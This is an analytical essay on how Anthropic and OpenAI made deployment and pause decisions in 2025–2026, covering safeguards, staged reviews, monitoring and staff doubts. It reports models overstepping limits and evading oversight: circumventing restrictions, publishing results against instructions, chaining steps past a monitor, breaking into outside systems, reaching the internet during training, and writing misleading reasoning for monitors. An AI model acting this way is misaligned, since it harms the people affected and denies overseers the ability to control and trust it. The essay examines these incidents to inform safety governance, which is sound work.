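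Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to them, and a preliminary system limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, this limit slows theft and gives security staff more time to notice it. If a hypothetical model's weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and an intruder could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without raising an alarm, the theft would take 100 days.

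Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That question became much less important as more capable models followed, and Anthropic was still running biological classifiers in 2026. The mid-2025 wet-lab trial found no clear benefit to novices from the leading models of that summer, which is weak evidence that Anthropic took the precaution before it was necessary. Anthropic also learned that it had not fully met its own conditions, because the classifiers had been off on its contractor platforms since the month it introduced them.

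### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI had to decide whether to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, which it defined as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent does research online, operates a web browser and runs code.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence of this ability. Its testers tried several ways of drawing out the model's best performance, including training a version that did not refuse, and still regarded their results as a lower bound. Web access could instead make the results overstate the model's reasoning, because an agent may find answers online that it could not work out itself. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, adds that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had not classified o3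 as High, so the company's standard of proof may have changed more than its models' abilities.

OpenAI treated the agent as High anyway. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's staff, wrote in a public post that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm (Fortune, 2025). The agent had to refuse requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for expert review.

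Some of the other conditions addressed the danger that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the agent. OpenAI switched off the agent's memory at launch, restricted what its code could download, and trained it to ask the user before taking steps such as completing a purchase. In one test, attackers tried to make the model fetch private data and send it out. It resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an older OpenAI agent built on o3. OpenAI released the model despite the lower score and relied on the other safeguards to make up the difference.

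Outside opinion was divided. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but questioned whether the framework would prevent misuse. *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that OpenAI did not make clear whether it claimed to have the security controls that its High level calls for, that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim, and that the company said nothing about misalignment. Both views are reasonable, since a company can be right to take a precaution and still give outsiders too little information to check it.

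The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI classified its next major model, GPT-5, as High in biology for the same reason, again without definitive evidence. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg news brief, reports that by December the company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk and bringing in outside cybersecurity specialists as advisers. This habit is safe, but outsiders can't tell from a "High" label whether OpenAI found a danger or failed to rule one out.

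### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, April to June 2026

Anthropic had to decide whether to give anyone outside the company access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

The main worry was Mythos's skill at attacking software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a later test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for a Windows flaw that was already public. Organisations often need days or weeks to install a fix for such a flaw, so someone with this ability could attack many of them before the fix is in place. Defenders could use the same skill to find weaknesses in their own systems, which is an argument for giving some of them access.

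In April Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners, which it later expanded, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. The company said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for these users. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic trained Mythos 5 for alignment but did not design it to be safe for general use. In Fable 5, filters pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8.

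This arrangement makes false alarms less disruptive. A student who asks an innocent question about toxins still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, so Anthropic can use a stricter filter than it could if every alarm ended in a refusal. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time. But anyone who gets past the filter reaches a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public two months earlier.

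The main change was that Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards, based on its own tests and red-teaming and on attacks by outsiders. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing its condition in April. However, "sufficient" has no fixed meaning, and a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to decide its safeguards have become sufficient. Outsiders could have judged the reversal much more easily if Anthropic had said in April how much effort a successful attack on the filters would have to take.

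After the launch, Anthropic found that its biology filter was diverting too many harmless requests, and retrained it. A more serious and unexpected problem followed in July, when Mythos 5 took harmful actions outside the bounds of a test that the UK's AI Security Institute was running. Anthropic had limited access to vetted users to prevent misuse, but this gave no protection here because the institute was a trusted tester and the model acted without being asked.

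### OpenAI's three pauses in 2026

OpenAI's hardest decisions of 2026 came before release, and the first was whether to let its own staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI's tests for internal deployment were suited to shorter tasks and had not revealed the behaviour that later caused trouble. The company allowed limited use and monitored it.

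OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one model often kept trying to get around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped when they met one. During one internal test, it published its work on a public website despite instructions to share the results only inside the company. In another case, it took a series of steps to get past a security check, and each step could look acceptable to a monitor that examined it alone.

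OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and trained this one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it until the user has reviewed what is happening. To test the changes, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and in July it reported several weeks without a serious evasion.

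The replay was a small test, and a model does not always repeat its misbehavior in the same situation, so the replay can't show how often the safeguards would fail. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries of their own. The information was harmless, but OpenAI would have had just as little chance of taking back dangerous information.

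The second pause came in August and covered training as well as use. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* reports that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra and paused some internal development. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the possible capability and the break-in as reasons for slowing down.

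OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs could provide more evidence about the model's behaviour. eWeek reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs during development. Some other work stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

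On 1 September OpenAI announced that further tests had persuaded it that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. This confirmed the suspicion behind the August precaution. On 28 September OpenAI held back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, more because of its conduct than its ability. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had to balance the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

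By then the third pause was under way. On 20 September a model in training had reached the public internet through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions. The company stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safety case for the run depended on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since monitors detected the access.

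OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming of the whole system before resuming training. Training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The August improvements had evidently not closed every gap. Still, the company could see at once from the written safety case which of its assumptions had failed. A general assurance that training was safe could not have shown this.

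### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI has since described a series of reviews that a model goes through as it moves from research to staff use to release. Each review checks for problems that the next stage would make worse, which reflects what went wrong in 2026.

At the research stage, the main task is to contain the model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that a run stops automatically if monitors detect a model online. According to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI has also proposed that several senior people, including a research leader, a safety leader and the chief scientist, review the written safety argument for each major training run. Any one of them could veto it. The leaders of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and a run would pause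 automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

Separate vetoes are useful if the reviewers notice different things. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one stops the run is 87.5%. But the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so all three might accept the same false assumption. A reviewer who believed the network restrictions worked would have had little reason to veto the run that failed in September.

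Before staff can use a model, OpenAI checks whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors would catch misbehavior. After the first pause, those checks also have to cover long tasks. Before public release, the company reviews the alerts from staff use and adds tests by outsiders, so a problem that takes weeks of real work to appear may be found while few people are using the model. This is clearly better than a single round of tests before launch, provided that staff use lasts long enough and an alert can delay the release.

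Stopping a model quickly also depends on noticing the problem. OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, so most of the delay would come before anyone gives the order. The long-running model took about an hour to reach the public website. An alert about its early attempts might have come in time, but a faster model could finish before staff heard about it.

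### How Anthropic's view of the risk changed

While OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic pointed to its 186-page Risk Report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some releases or starting with selected partners, but neither was stopping.

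Yet in that same August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. One of those incidents dated from January, so the earlier rating had been too optimistic about models that Anthropic had already assessed.

The two positions are compatible, because a risk can be higher than a company thought and still low enough for it to continue. But the argument against a pause depended on the safeguards working, and by October 2026 there was more reason to doubt that they would. That month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.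 Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, much as OpenAI had done for training.

Most published revisions from this period raised the estimated risk. OpenAI at first could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and later confirmed it, and Anthropic raised its estimate of past biological risk after finding the gap on its contractor platforms. This pattern suggests that the original assessments were somewhat optimistic. It may overstate that optimism, because an incident forces a company to reconsider, while a period without incidents seldom leads anyone to publish a lower rating. Public use of Opus 4.6 did make METR more confident that the risk from that model was very low.

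### Why a gate at release comes too late

A review just before public release protects against criminals who can't use the model until the developer opens access. But a model with tools can cause harm as soon as someone runs it, and developers run it many times during training and testing. The models that entered Hugging Face's systems had not passed a release review, and no release review could have stopped them. eWeek notes that Meta has disclosed a similar incident during evaluations.

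Testing can add to the danger. To find out whether a model can attack a well-protected system, testers have to give it tools, a target and plenty of time, and they may remove its safety training so that refusals don't hide its ability. If the test environment fails to contain the model, people outside face a capable model with fewer restraints than the version customers get. A developer that skips the test avoids this danger but knows less when it decides whether to release the model.

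Theft is another early risk, because an intruder can steal weights that the developer never meant to publish. A model's influence on later models, through code and training data, is also an early risk. Keeping a model internal does not remove either risk.

OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards even during development addresses part of this problem. But a developer has to test a model to learn that it is Critical. OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical in early August and confirmed it on 1 September. It sensibly acted on the suspicion, since waiting for confirmation would have left the model under weaker controls for those weeks.

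The release decision still matters. Expanding access from a few thousand employees to millions of users brings in people with bad intentions and removes much of the developer's ability to monitor use. But a developer also needs to make separate, earlier decisions about training and internal use, because the release decision comes too late to govern either.

### Doubts among the staff

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

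Some writers think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Under one proposal, companies would keep future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders only narrower products based on them. That would reduce misuse by customers but do little about a model that evades its controls inside the company. It would also leave the most capable systems with the people outsiders can observe least.

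Sources also told Mills that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, this weakens the evidence at every stage of review. Some employees fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety, and several think executives don't understand how severe the risks have become.

Neither company accepted that its models could not be released safely. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

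The article can't show what share of staff agree, because two dozen sources are not a representative sample and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources know about models that outsiders have never seen, and their worries are consistent with the incidents the companies have confirmed. Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees to support its claim that Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research. A company that accepts its employees' reassuring judgements as evidence should also take their doubts seriously. A well-designed anonymous survey would be an easy way to find out how widespread those doubts are.

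### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened in these cases if the company had made the opposite decision. If Anthropic had released Opus 4 under Level 2, perhaps nobody would have used it to make a weapon. A year without an attack can't show whether Level 3 was necessary. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack was one in 1,000 without the extra protections and one in 10,000 with them. The probability of a year without an attack would be 99.9% without the protections and 99.99% with them, so observing one would give almost no evidence of whether the protections had reduced the risk.

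The harm done by caution is just as hard to measure. While Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, other defenders could not use it, and nobody knows how many flaws they would have fixed. OpenAI's pauses delayed training by days or weeks, but may have prevented incidents that would have done far more harm than the delays.

Anthropic came closest to observing use without the filter by accident, on its contractor platforms. The lack of clearly concerning misuse there is mild evidence that the filter had few attacks to stop among people like the contractors, but malicious members of the public could have used the model without being hired first. OpenAI made a more deliberate comparison by replaying similar situations with the same model before and after the safeguards changed. Developers can use replays to study common misbehaviour, but not catastrophes that have never happened.

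Outsiders can use the record to check specific predictions. OpenAI had written that its model could not reach the internet, and on 20 September it learned that the model could. A rating of "very low" is much harder to check without the criteria that METR had asked Anthropic for.
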